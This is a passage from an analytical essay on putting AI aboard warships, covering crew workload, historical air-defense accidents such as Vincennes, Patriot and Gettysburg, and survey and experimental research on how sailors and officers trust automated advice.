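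That doesn't mean the helicopter could fly with half its crew. Some of the work moved to operators on the ground, who had to label any unfamiliar sound the sonobuoys picked up, retrain the model and send the update to the helicopter. The company says retraining took less than five minutes, but it needs people who can recognize the sound. A company engineer told Fabey, in *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*, that the system did better than expected at initial identification. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) also relies on the company's description. None of these accounts gives a rate of false alarms or missed submarines, which a captain would need before taking an operator away.

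The five destroyers due to get AI vessel detection will use cameras and infrared sensors to spot and classify nearby ships. According to Naval Today, the system warns sailors on the bridge about vessels on a dangerous course and shows the same vessels and their predicted movements in the combat information center (CIC). It also records contacts automatically, which should save sailors from copying them into paper logs but doesn't replace any watchstanders.

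The Navy's surface force is also running some smaller trials. Fox, the chief strategy officer of the task force that runs them, described three in spring 2026. The first is a radar-maintenance assistant, an open model that runs on a laptop and so works without a network. So far it mainly saves maintainers time and hasn't made the radar noticeably more reliable. The second is the camera kit that came before the vessel-detection system. It automates photographing interesting vessels as they pass, a job that used to send a photographer running to the side of the ship. The third teaches sailors to write software. Fox worries that one ship could end up with three or more assistants from different Navy offices, each on its own hardware, which would give a crew of 300 more equipment to look after.

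At the same exercise, an uncrewed Saildrone vessel launched two missiles. Lockheed Martin (2026) describes the combat system as remotely operated, so the launch still relied on a human operator elsewhere and does not show that watchstanders are unnecessary.

None of these systems has replaced a watchstander on a destroyer. They save sailors some time and routine work, or let the same number of people monitor more. Those savings could eventually add up to a whole job, but only if they all come from one person's work. If an AI saves ten sailors 10 percent of their time each, it has saved one sailor's worth of work, but the ship still needs all ten.

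### Jobs that merge and jobs that need a second person

Two jobs are good candidates for merging when they use the same information and are busy at different times. Keeping the log and watching the radar picture probably qualify, once software writes most of the log. Tracking and identification use the same information, but both get busier when more aircraft appear. If each takes 30 percent of a sailor's time on a quiet night and 70 percent during an attack, one sailor can do both until the attack, when together they need 140 percent. For one sailor to do both jobs, the AI has to reduce the work during an attack, not just on an average night.

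A ship could plan to divide the job between two people again when it gets busy, but the *John S. McCain* collision shows how dangerous that can be. In Martinovic's account, one sailor was handling both steering and speed as the ship entered a crowded strait. The captain saw that he was struggling and ordered the work divided between two stations. The sailor transferred both controls by mistake and thought he had lost the steering, and the ship turned into the path of another vessel. The console allowed the split, but the people using it did not know it well enough to manage one in traffic. A sailor who shares a watch with an AI would need to practice handing half the work to another person under pressure.

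Software can also help one member of a team without helping another. Stevenson studied pairs in a vehicle, each with a driver and a lookout. Automation reduced the driver's workload, but the lookout's workload, which was higher overall, stayed the same. If a navy measured only the workload of the sailor with the AI, it could miss the extra checking that falls to the TAO.

Cross-checking is harder to merge because its value comes from having two separate judgments. On the carrier off Virginia, the TAO caught a misleading label that a junior watchstander had accepted. An AI can also provide a second judgment, but the benefit depends on how the two are combined. Suppose a sailor and an AI each miss 5 percent of dangerous tracks, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both examine every track and either can raise the alarm, they miss 0.25 percent. If the sailor examines only the tracks the AI picks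 out, they miss almost 10 percent, because both have to recognize a dangerous track for it to be noticed. Only the second arrangement saves labor, but it misses more dangerous tracks than the sailor or the AI would alone.

A second person doesn't guarantee safety either. Before the *Fitzgerald* collision, a lookout saw the other ship coming, but the officer on the bridge wasn't concerned. The team in the CIC, who had their own radar picture, told the bridge nothing about the ship.

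Having one sailor on watch also leaves less cover for illness. If one of the three sailors who share a station falls ill, the other two go from eight hours of watch a day to twelve. A four-person watch needs twelve sailors, and if one of them falls ill and the others can cover the work, each stands about 8.7 hours. The smaller team may cope just as well on a normal day and still be much more fragile. It also loses a safeguard at the change of watch. Four people can swap over one at a time, so somebody in the room always remembers the last hour, but a lone sailor's replacement has only the handover brief and what the AI has recorded.

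Damage control is the hardest job to do with fewer people. After a bomb tore open the destroyer USS *Cole* in October 2000 and killed 17 of the crew, the survivors fought flooding for days. An agent like IBIS could identify which compartment to save first, and remotely operated valves and pumps would help. People would still have to carry hoses, brace bulkheads and move the wounded. The number needed depends on the damage and the size of the ship, not on how the CIC is staffed.

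This is a reason to decide the size of the watch separately from the size of the crew. A navy that cut the watch from four stations to two but kept all twelve qualified sailors would save nothing on wages, but each sailor would stand half as much watch, and all twelve would be aboard if the ship were hit.

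## What accidents with automated air defense show

A smaller watch has fewer people to notice when a sailor relies on a machine too much or too little. Air-defense crews have made both mistakes, and in *AI Safety*, a report for the US Navy, Lewis (2019) warned against repeating them with AI. Of the five cases below, only the Patriot shootdowns come close to the popular picture of a crew obeying a computer. The others include a frigate that never fired and a cruiser that shot down a jet from its own strike group.

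### USS *Stark*: defenses left unused

On the evening of May 17, 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet flying down the Persian Gulf attacked the American frigate USS *Stark*. The ship did not have Aegis, but it carried a Phalanx gun, anti-aircraft missiles and decoys. Its crew knew about the jet long before the attack because a US radar plane was sending them the jet's position. When the jet turned toward the ship, the watch in the combat information center (CIC) was slow to notice. The crew radioed two warnings and got no answer. The pilot fired two Exocet missiles, and a lookout saw the first only seconds before it hit. The attack killed 37 sailors.

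The crew never fired a weapon or launched a decoy, and they had left the Phalanx gun out of automatic mode. Automatic mode might not have been enough, because the gun was near the stern and the missiles came from ahead. The crew would probably have had to turn the ship as well. An operator had also reportedly silenced the alarm on the receiver that detects other radars because it went off so often.

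Iraqi jets regularly flew down the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran, and the crew assumed this one was doing the same. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, found that the rules of engagement already allowed the captain to defend his ship. It blamed him and the tactical action officer (TAO) for an unprepared watch, and both later left the Navy.

Lee and See distinguish between trusting a machine and relying on it. *Stark*'s crew failed to rely on Phalanx mainly because they trusted the Iraqi pilot. There is little sign that they doubted the gun, so this is not a clear case of undertrust. A captain has good reasons to keep an automatic gun switched off near aircraft he thinks are harmless. The error was therefore more in judging the threat than in judging the machine.

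The Navy then gave its captains in the Gulf revised rules. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the new rules stressed that captains did not have to wait to be shot at and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships. That was a reasonable lesson from *Stark*, but it made captains more likely to fire on an aircraft that posed no threat.

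### USS *Vincennes*: accurate data and wrong reports

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Iran had recently moved F-14s there, and the crew had warnings of a possible attack over the July 4 weekend. The airliner was 27 minutes behind schedule, which made the crew's list of commercial flights less helpful. The ship's radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away. About seven minutes later, two missiles from *Vincennes* destroyed it and killed all 290 people aboard.

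The crew first labeled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" because the regional command had told them to label every track from Iran that way. Then the identification supervisor saw a military IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code appeared on a separate display, which accepted replies only from an area that the operator selected by hand and that did not move with the aircraft. The supervisor had set this area over Bandar Abbas, and the reply may have come from a military plane on the ground there. Aegis had attached only one code to the track, of the type that airliners use.

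The word "F-14" spread quickly over the ship's internal voice circuits. One officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he waited, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The aircraft did not answer any of the ship's radio warnings. In the last half minute before Rogers decided, a petty officer reported over the circuit that the aircraft was descending, when it was in fact an airliner that was still climbing.

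Investigators established this by comparing what watchstanders remembered with the ship's computer recordings of the radar data and the button presses at many of the consoles.

| Moment | Recorded by Aegis | Recalled by a watchstander |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 25 miles away | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| Aircraft 15 miles away | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| Around the order to fire | 12,000 feet, climbing, 380 knots | 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots |

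The crew were broadcasting the aircraft's correct altitude. Their successive warnings to it gave 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, which matched the recordings. But the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude as it changed. Someone had to read it from a small display at a console. The officer advising Rogers on the air battle had such a display directly in front of him but didn't check it. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning colleagues he had found reliable.

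The investigators thought that stress, fixation on a task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. One reviewer used the term "scenario fulfillment", meaning that someone already convinced of a story misreads the evidence to fit it. The petty officer was sure he was watching an F-14 on an attack run, and such a plane would probably descend.

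The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who led US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. He thought the crew would have treated the aircraft as a threat even without the F-14 label. Crowe found no culpable conduct aboard and put the main blame on Iran. As American officers judging an American ship, they had reasons to prefer that conclusion.

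The best comparison is the frigate USS *Sides*, which was about 18 miles away. It was the same class of ship as *Stark* and did not have Aegis. Its captain judged the aircraft to be no threat, and two of his crew recalled identifying it as an Iranian pilgrim flight. They had an easier job, since nobody was shooting at them and the aircraft wasn't heading their way. Still, they showed that a crew with less advanced equipment could judge the same flight correctly.

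*Vincennes* is therefore a poor example of people believing a computer over their own judgment. Crowe wrote that Aegis "performed as designed" and that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. Rogers turned the firing key, so the system did not fire by itself. The crew gave too much weight to one reading from a device pointed at the wrong place, and too little to the altitude and speed on their own consoles. Some were also clumsy with the equipment. One operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar for the missiles, but it had no effect because an inexperienced officer had not completed the steps needed to allow the request.

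Supporters of AI often treat the shootdown as a case of overload, as the 2017 USNI Blog post does, and they are partly right. An assistant that announced "still climbing" might have saved 290 people. Crowe asked for a marker on the large screen to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, which is much simpler than an assistant or the decision aid that TADMUS later produced.

### Patriot in 2003: crews taught to trust the software

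Patriot is a land-based US Army air-defense system, but its automatic mode poses much the same problem as Aegis's. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on March 23. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew believed it was aimed at them. They got no IFF reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. With about a minute to decide, they fired.

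A British board of inquiry found that the criteria for recognizing such a missile were too broad. The crew had trained mainly on generic threats and had little preparation for false alarms. The battery was also working alone because the equipment that would have linked it to the wider network had not arrived, so nobody outside the van could easily correct the misidentification.

On April 2, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the launchers were on standby when a headquarters saw the false track and told the battery to bring them to "ready", intending only that the crew prepare. But the system was still in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. If this account is right, the problem was more that people misunderstood what their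 order would make the system do than that they believed it too readily.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It found that Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the places it was defending, and had probably destroyed them all. But it also found that IFF had performed badly and that the batteries had too little information about the air traffic around them. Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

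The Army had a reason for this training. It had built Patriot's automatic mode for heavy missile attacks, in which a crew that questioned every label might die. In Iraq, allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those nine missiles. If every flight had passed within range of a Patriot radar, a classifier that mistook only one in 20,000 for a missile would still have made that mistake about twice. Crews therefore had much less reason to trust a missile label in Iraq than they would in a barrage, as with the classifier on a quiet patrol.

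John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for the Army since its early years, studied the shootdowns at the Army's request. He described the crews' attitude as "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". He blamed the Army more than the operators, because it had taught them to follow drills and given them little practice at judging when the system might be wrong. Tests before the shootdowns had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft.

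This is the clearest example of overtrust among the five cases, but the crew that shot down the Tornado was in a harder position than that word suggests. They believed that if the label was right, they had a minute to live. To be more skeptical, they would have had to risk their lives on a doubt that nothing on their screens supported.

### USS *Gettysburg*: when no reply means very little

The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was supposed to coordinate air defense for the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts in the Red Sea. Early on December 22, 2024, it fired two missiles at the carrier's F/A-18s as they came in to land. The first missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. *Gettysburg*'s crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but didn't fire at it.

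Much had gone wrong beforehand. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had no part in planning that night's strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. Its IFF had failed repeatedly. Link 16, the radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had also failed repeatedly and was down for about three hours that evening. The Houthis fired back sooner than the crew expected. Then the ship had to reduce its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having radar trouble.

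The CIC also changed watches while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the IFF was malfunctioning. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, though other information should have shown that they were friendly. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the crew believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. They took the remaining contacts for Houthi cruise missiles.

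An aircraft's failure to answer an IFF challenge is good evidence that it is hostile only if the equipment works. Suppose, for illustration, that nine friendly aircraft approach for every enemy missile. If the IFF misses replies from 1 percent of the friendly aircraft, about 8 percent of the silent contacts are friendly. If it misses replies from half of them, about 82 percent are. The watch needed to know about the fault because, with the IFF broken, a silent contact heading for the carrier could easily be one of the carrier's jets.

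The fault may also have removed a safeguard. According to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a Station HYPO commentary from before the investigation's release, the ship automatically challenges a target before any missile shot and will not fire if the target returns a valid coded reply. This check can't protect a friendly aircraft if its reply doesn't register.

Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found that he had little grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. They described the crew's assumption that IFF and Link 16 were working as "expectation and false belief", according to Air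 Force Times.

*Gettysburg* is therefore a case of overtrust in the equipment that supplied the evidence. No published account describes the combat system recommending the shot or firing by itself. Even an operator who distrusted AI advice could make the same mistake by forgetting to ask whether the IFF was working.

The investigators also concluded that watchstanders across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They wanted more "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when someone senior is about to make a mistake. After the first shot, someone said on a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The carrier group's battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes, well after the cruiser had launched both missiles.

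U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, backup and cohesion, and doesn't mention the equipment faults. But a senior officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and The War Zone reported that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown. Better teamwork might have prevented the accident, but so might a large on-screen warning that IFF was unreliable. The released report is heavily redacted, so outsiders can't easily judge whether teamwork or equipment mattered more.

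### A label that meant "cannot rule it out"

The false alarm on the carrier off Virginia was the least serious of these events, and nobody fired. The software labeled each track as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. The junior watchstander did not know this and reported the label as an identified threat. The TAO rejected the report because the ship was in home waters, the supposed threat could not plausibly have been there, and intelligence placed it somewhere else.

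The setting was defensible, since a navy might well want software to keep a dangerous possibility in view until somebody excludes it. But "this could be a bomber" and "this is a bomber" call for different responses, and the watchstander could not tell from the display which was meant. The instruction to *Vincennes* to label every track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy" had a similar flaw. People ashore wrote it as a precaution, but once the label was attached to an aircraft, it could look like something the crew had learned about that aircraft. Crist later ordered a correction to that guidance.

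The false alarm also led to undertrust, mostly of people. Dorton and Harper report that the watchstander became afraid to make decisive calls, and they worry that the TAO might have hesitated over a real warning from the same section. The misunderstood setting could therefore have contributed both to the false alarm and, later, to a missed attack.

This story is one of nine collected from people who had used AI in intelligence work, four about gaining trust in a system and five about losing it. All five stories of lost trust involved a poor understanding of how the system reached its results, while only three involved errors or false alarms. In one story, a ship's captain could not tell whether it was safe to override a navigation tool's recommendation. Nine remembered incidents can't establish how common such problems are, and the account of the carrier case can't be checked against a public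 investigation because there is none. But the stories suggest that some users find it easier to forgive a mistake they understand than a result they can't explain.

### Comparing the five cases

| Case | What the equipment showed | What the crew believed | Official finding | Main trust failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stark* | An Iraqi jet turning toward the ship | It would not attack them | Unprepared watch; the rules allowed self-defense | Automatic defenses unused, mostly from trust in the pilot |
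| *Vincennes* | A climbing aircraft with an airliner's type of code, plus one stray military code | A descending F-14 | Accurate data, wrong reports, no culpable conduct | Overtrust in one reading and in colleagues; good data ignored |
| Patriot | Missiles that were really a Tornado and a false track | The missiles were real | Poor IFF, too much automation, operators trained to trust it | Overtrust in the software's labels; automatic mode misunderstood |
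| *Gettysburg* | Unknown contacts, with IFF faulty | Cruise missiles, with IFF working | Unreasonable decision; poor training and backup | Overtrust in faulty equipment |
| Carrier off Virginia | The most dangerous type not ruled out | An identified threat | None published | Overtrust from a misunderstood setting |

Four of the five accidents involve overtrust in some piece of equipment, but undertrust may be more common than this count suggests because it is easier to miss. A crew that wrongly shoots down an aircraft leaves wreckage and usually faces an investigation, while a crew that ignores a correct warning about a missile that then misses may never learn of its mistake. Wrongful shots can also get little notice if they fail. In February 2024 a German warship fired at an American drone over the Red Sea, and Business Insider reports that the missiles never reached it because of a fault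 in the ship's radar system.

To find out which error is more common, a navy would have to count how often crews accept and reject the machine's output, both when it is right and when it is wrong. Accident reports mostly cover cases where a crew accepted something wrong. Data from the US Navy's many successful engagements in the Red Sea would help cover the other cases, but little of it is public. Ships may already record much of the data needed for this count. Even in 1988, the tapes from *Vincennes* preserved the button presses at many consoles, though not at the captain's or the TAO's.

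Several crews lacked a fact about their equipment that somebody else knew or could have looked up, such as where the IFF display was pointed, what "ready" would do in automatic mode, or that the IFF was broken. Advice to trust the machine less would have been poor on *Vincennes*, where the crew needed to look at it more. It might have helped on *Gettysburg*, but only if the crew had doubted the IFF in particular. Making crews trust automation more, or less, across the board would have fixed some of these errors and worsened others.

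None of these systems was a modern learned model, so the cases are a limited guide for a navy that wants to put one on watch. After the Tornado shootdown, investigators could identify the criteria that were too broad, and engineers could narrow them. A learned model may have no single criterion to correct. But a model that weighed an aircraft's climb, speed, route and IFF code together might well have identified Flight 655 as a likely airliner. It is uncertain whether the officer who ignored the altitude in front of him would have accepted that classification, and laboratory experiments on automation bias can test such questions more directly than accident reports can. On *Gettysburg*, a learned model would have received the same faulty IFF data as the crew, and it could have made the same mistake unless someone had designed it to detect the fault.

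## What surveys and experiments show about trust in military AI

An AI that is right 99 percent of the time about both hostile and harmless tracks can still raise mostly false alarms, like the classifier on a quiet patrol described earlier. If 5 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, it will flag about 15, and only about 5 of those will be hostile. Labeling every track harmless would be right 99.5 percent of the time, more often than the AI, but would miss all 5 hostile tracks and leave the ship undefended against them.

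The AI's "harmless" label deserves much more trust than its "hostile" label. A track that the AI calls harmless has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being hostile, while a track that it calls hostile is twice as likely to be harmless as hostile. Checking 15 alarms is not much work, and it helps even if the sailor is less accurate than the AI. If the sailor judges 90 percent of tracks correctly, about 82 percent of the alarms they confirm will be real, up from 33 percent, though they will also dismiss about one hostile track in ten. The check helps only if the sailor judges each track independently instead of just agreeing with the label, so it matters a great deal what people do when they disagree with the machine.

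### Stated trust, reliance and performance

Researchers can ask people how much they trust a system, record how often they follow it, or score how well the person and the system do the job together. CSET also lists physiological measures, such as brain activity and facial expressions. Different measures can give very different results. In the invented example below, three sailors each review 100 AI labels, 90 of which are right. Whenever they reject a label, they choose the opposite one.

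| Sailor | Stated trust, out of 5 | Labels accepted | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 4 | 90, all of them right | 100 |
| Brown | 4 | 90, including the 10 wrong ones | 80 |
| Clark | 2 | 100 | 90 |

Adams and Brown give the same rating and accept the same number of labels, but Brown accepts every wrong label and rejects only correct ones, so Brown would have done better to accept everything. Clark trusts the AI least but relies on it most, perhaps because Clark has no time to check. Even the last column doesn't account for speed. If Adams needs a minute for each track, a perfect score won't help against a missile that arrives in 35 seconds.

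An experimenter can separate good reliance from bad by recording each person's answer before and after they see the AI's. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people using AI to detect intrusions into drones, uses this method to measure how often people switch answers when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Someone who always accepts the AI's answer gets a perfect score on the first measure and zero on the second.

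### What officers say they would trust

The best-known surveys of US officers measure only stated trust. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The services draw their future generals and admirals from this group. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, according to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology, and rated their trust in the technology. The scenarios randomly varied nine features at once, including how precise the AI was, who controlled it and how many civilians died. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate the effect of each feature separately.

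On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from 0.59 for moderately precise AI to 0.70 for the most precise. Trust averaged 0.68 when people and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous, and autonomy lowered trust more when the AI carried out strikes. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with average trust falling to 0.47 in the scenarios with the most deaths. Trust varied little between AI on the ground, in the air and in space, and no scenario put the AI on a ship.

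One officer wrote that for a strike system with no accountable human, they wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy." This could mean that the AI is right on 95 percent of tracks or that 95 percent of its alarms are real. Under the first meaning, the AI in the opening example would raise about 55 alarms, of which about 50 would be false. Under the second, even the 99 percent AI falls far short, since only a third of its alarms are real. An officer who approves "95 percent" without specifying which meaning applies could end up with a system whose alarms are mostly false.

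Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reports a separate experiment at the same two colleges. Officers read about AI that made either tactical or strategic decisions, overseen by either a human or a machine, and a baseline group read a version that specified neither. Trust fell furthest, to 18.8 percent below the baseline, for strategic AI under machine oversight. For tactical AI under machine oversight, the closest of the four to automatic ship defense, officers supported the technology more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this a serious problem and suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept the technology. But an officer can also want a system available without trusting it much. Captain Galluch trusted Auto-Special very little, but he still wanted it for an attack too large for his watch to handle.

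Younger people may trust military AI more readily. Lushenko repeated the conjoint survey with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. Modern War Institute reports that the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate AI, particularly when it contributed a lot to the mission.

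Miron and colleagues surveyed senior British officers. According to Lushenko, these officers weighed largely the same considerations as the Americans. CSET cites a global survey in which 70 percent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25 percent in the United States. The respondents were members of the public, so the gap is weak evidence of how a Chinese crew would use a combat system.

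The respondents in Lushenko's surveys did not use an AI, so their answers are a better guide to which systems a senior officer would approve than to how a watchstander would respond to a label on the screen.

### What people do when the AI disagrees

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was right, so about half were wrong. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively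 tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time after seeing advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If they are right, a short introductory course could make sailors more inclined to follow an AI, and only longer experience would make them less inclined to. But the experiment didn't train anyone, and people who know a lot about AI probably differ from others in many ways.

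Changing an answer after AI advice can be reasonable. The average participant got 2.65 of the 5 practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. People who got every practice aircraft right changed 18 percent of their answers, compared with over 25 percent for people who got none right.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compares the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The groups' stated trust in AI was almost identical, at 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the civilians on a scale from 0 to 1, but the cadets changed fewer of their answers after advice from either kind of adviser (14 percent, compared with 23 percent for the civilians).

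The cadets were also less likely than civilians to follow wrong AI advice. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI in 3.9 percent of rounds and civilians in 9.0 percent. Those percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

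They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time, and conclude that people undertrusted the AI much more often than they overtrusted it. That conclusion is shaky because the study counts people as following advice only if they changed their answer, so a cadet who was right from the start and agreed with the AI seems to count as having rejected it. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right. If they did as well in the easier rounds, roughly 200 of their 229 "rejections" were agreement. The drone study's measures avoid this problem because they include only cases where the person and the AI disagree.

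The result about wrong advice is sounder, but its cause is hard to identify. West Point teaches cadets about AI and about making decisions under pressure, which may have helped. But the cadets were also better at the task before any advice appeared, and they took the survey three years after the civilians, by which time far more people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference. The result is still encouraging for Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, who studied air-defense and other accidents in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) and think organizations can reduce automation bias through training, design and procedures.

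Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of good calibration, and on a real ship it would be sensible. In the experiment, however, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. This should worry anyone who certifies these systems, because a reassuring description was enough to increase reliance.

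### Explanations, confidence displays and past mistakes

Designers often hope that people will trust an AI the right amount if it explains itself or shows how confident it is. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested both methods in a simplified naval simulation, where people used an imperfect decision aid to avoid collisions between ships. In one experiment, participants who learned beforehand which factors the aid used followed its advice more and performed better. In another, showing the aid's confidence beside each recommendation brought no benefit.

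A second military-themed experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission with help from an automated aid that was right 75 percent of the time. The researchers consulted the Australian military on what the aid should show. Participants got better at telling when to accept its advice when it showed how it had made its calculations, but information about its confidence did not help.

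One possible reason is that an explanation gives people something to check. If an assistant shows that it labeled a track hostile because the track didn't answer an IFF challenge, a sailor who knows that the IFF is broken can discount the label. The sailor couldn't do that with a display that reads only "97 percent confident." An explanation might have helped on *Gettysburg*.

The explanation probably has to be specific. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with an AI's help, and explanations citing particular evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent. Vaguer explanations can do harm. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier studies in which people believed long, plausible explanations without checking whether they were accurate or even logical. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, since a user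 who already trusts the AI may need a reason to doubt it.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) found almost the reverse of the two military-style experiments. Text explanations barely changed how much people relied on the AI, while showing its confidence helped them follow it when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. The studies used different tasks, and the quality of the confidence scores may also have differed. A score is useful only if it matches how often the AI is right, so an AI that shows 90 percent should be right about 90 percent of the time. *AI, Take the Wheel* notes that modern neural networks often don't meet this standard.

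On a warship, even an accurate score could mislead. The AI in the opening example could correctly display "99 percent accurate" next to a hostile label that has a one-in-three chance of being right. To show the one-in-three figure, the software would need to estimate how common hostile tracks are in those waters that day, and update that estimate when war broke out.

Getting people to follow an aid more also helps only while the aid is more accurate than they are. Suppose a sailor alone is right 60 percent of the time and an aid is right 75 percent of the time. A sailor who always follows the aid improves to 75 percent. If jamming then cuts the aid's accuracy to 50 percent and the sailor keeps following it, the sailor also drops to 50 percent, which is worse than working alone.

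Seeing the aid make mistakes should help people notice such a change, and some evidence supports this. In Pharmer and colleagues' second experiment, people followed the aid less on harder problems, where it was also less reliable. But people may not see enough mistakes to learn from. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. On the other hand, Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people who had seen a system fail distrusted it even though it was normally very reliable.

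### Whether reliability comes first

CSET found that US defense researchers have mostly tried to "build trust into the system" by making it more reliable, robust and transparent, and have done less to study trust in human-machine teams directly. On this view, trust will follow once engineers make the AI work. CSET considers such engineering necessary but not sufficient.

In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026), who directs a research department at the US Army War College, argues that the important question is whether people and machines together can understand a changing situation and adapt to it. He calls this cognitive fit. It depends on whether the system presents the relevant information without overloading people and helps them reach plausible explanations, and whether feedback leads them to revise those explanations.

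He concedes that reliability is a reasonable standard for software that classifies objects, because an operator can in principle check the answer and developers can retrain a model that gets it wrong. He objects to using the same standard for plans and predictions. A plan may fail and still have been the best one available, so its outcome doesn't show whether the advice was good. He borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which don't. On a watch, identifying an aircraft's type is a puzzle, while predicting what its pilot will do next is closer to a mystery, even though the crew may find out within a minute.

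Pfaff also draws on Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. That fits with what Lyell and Coiera found, but it doesn't make a worse AI safer. If an AI missed 10 percent of missiles and the crew caught nine in ten of those, 1 percent would still go undetected. That is ten times as many as with an AI that missed 0.1 percent, even if the crew caught none of its misses.

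Another weakness is that fit is harder to measure than accuracy, and Pfaff argues for fit but gives no experimental results. He compares a well-adapted force to a predator, which needs to catch only enough prey to survive. But a ship defending itself is in the position of the prey, and one missile it fails to stop may sink it.

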